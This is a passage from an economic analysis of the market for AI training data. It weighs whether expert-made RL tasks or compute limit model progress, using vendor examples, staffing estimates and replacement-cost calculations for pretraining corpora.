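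Spending on data and compute also overlaps. Dagher reports that Mercor spends more on tokens than on employees, because it uses models to generate data and judge attempts. Some of the money developers pay for data therefore goes to compute. Developers also use their own chips to generate synthetic text and run the attempts from which an agent learns, which would be counted as compute spending even though it produces training data.

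### Why a small bill can hide a shortage

Data could be limiting progress even though developers could double their data budgets without much affecting their total spending. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, and a developer can't buy tasks that nobody can supply.

The share of spending that goes to training tasks does not show whether tasks or chips are the scarcer input. If a developer has enough chips to train on 50,000 good tasks a month, but its vendors can deliver only 40,000 at $1,000 each, more tasks would improve the model and more chips would not. With tasks costing $40 million and chips $1.6 billion, tasks make up about 2 per cent of the combined cost. If the vendors could deliver 60,000, chips would be the limit instead, but tasks would make up a similar share, about 3 per cent.

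Even with enough money, staffing a large review takes time. Reviewing 100,000 tasks as thoroughly as GDPval would take about 908,000 hours. At $47 an hour, that costs $43 million, or 0.2 per cent of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for the year. About 450 full-time reviewers could finish in a year, but finishing in a month would take about 5,400. They would need training in the project's standards, and only people who already understood those standards could train them.

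There is some direct evidence of such a limit. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only constraint on revenue was how fast the company could make tasks of the required quality. Vendors also compete for the people who run these projects. In February 2026, Mercor approached employees of its rival micro1 with what one message called an "extremely aggressive offer", according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026). Both are single examples, and a founder has reasons to describe demand as unlimited.

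A trial by Mercor suggests that a modest amount of data can still bring large gains. EconoTimes reports that specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to further train a Qwen model, which then solved 27.3 per cent of 480 separate test tasks on the first try, up from 16.1 per cent. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million. Mercor published the result to advertise its services, and the training tasks may have closely resembled the test. Still, if another purchase of this size can add 11 percentage points, there is still useful data for developers to buy.

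The premium for exclusive use is weaker evidence than it seems. Dagher takes it as a sign of how much developers value having data that rivals lack. But a vendor that sells a task to one customer gives up sales to others. If it could otherwise have sold the task to four or five developers, charging four to five times as much only replaces the lost income.

Some evidence weighs against a lasting shortage. A vendor selling something scarce could charge much more than its costs, yet Mercor keeps only about a third of its revenue after direct costs. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, doubts that data-labelling start-ups have any long-term advantage over competitors. Dagher disagrees, citing a count in which four American companies hold more than 75 per cent of the market and arguing that customers can't easily leave them. Scale AI's experience supports Palazzolo's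 view. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several developers largely stopped buying from it, and Surge and Mercor took over much of the work.

This suggests that expert hours are fairly easy to buy, and that the limit is the supply of people who can turn those hours into sound tasks. A shortage of these people can constrain any one project, but it can ease over a few years as vendors train more reviewers and developers build their own teams.

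### Replacement cost

Another way to value data is by the cost of making it again. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what developers would have to pay people to write their models' training text. Even at low wages, the writing would cost at least ten times as much as the training runs.

DeepSeek V4's training corpus of 33 trillion tokens corresponds to about 25 trillion words. Paying people $10 an hour to write that much, at 500 words an hour, would cost 2 cents a word, or about $500 billion in total. That is 26 times OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026.

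The $500 billion is a replacement cost, not the price of the text or a measure of its scarcity. The price is what a developer pays, which for most web pages is little more than the cost of crawling them. No developer would pay $500 billion to commission the corpus, and much of it would not be worth commissioning at all, since cleaning removes most of what a crawler collects. Scarcity depends on how much one more document would improve the model and how hard it is to get, so text that would be expensive to replace can still be plentiful for a developer who has not yet collected all of it.

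Replacement cost also depends on the method. Rephrasing web pages cost 6 cents per million tokens in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments. At that rate, a model could write 33 trillion tokens for about $2 million. Paying people to write them would cost $500 billion, or 250,000 times as much, but the rewritten pages would take nearly all their information from the originals. Neither the computing cost nor the labour cost measures how much a model would learn.

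Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is more useful as an argument about fairness. They argue that the people who produce training data should receive most of the money spent on making a model, and the gap shows how much unpaid work developers rely on. It also explains why data collection could not stay cheap if developers hired writers. By contrast, developers have to pay for a new RL task to be made, so its price is much closer to its replacement cost.
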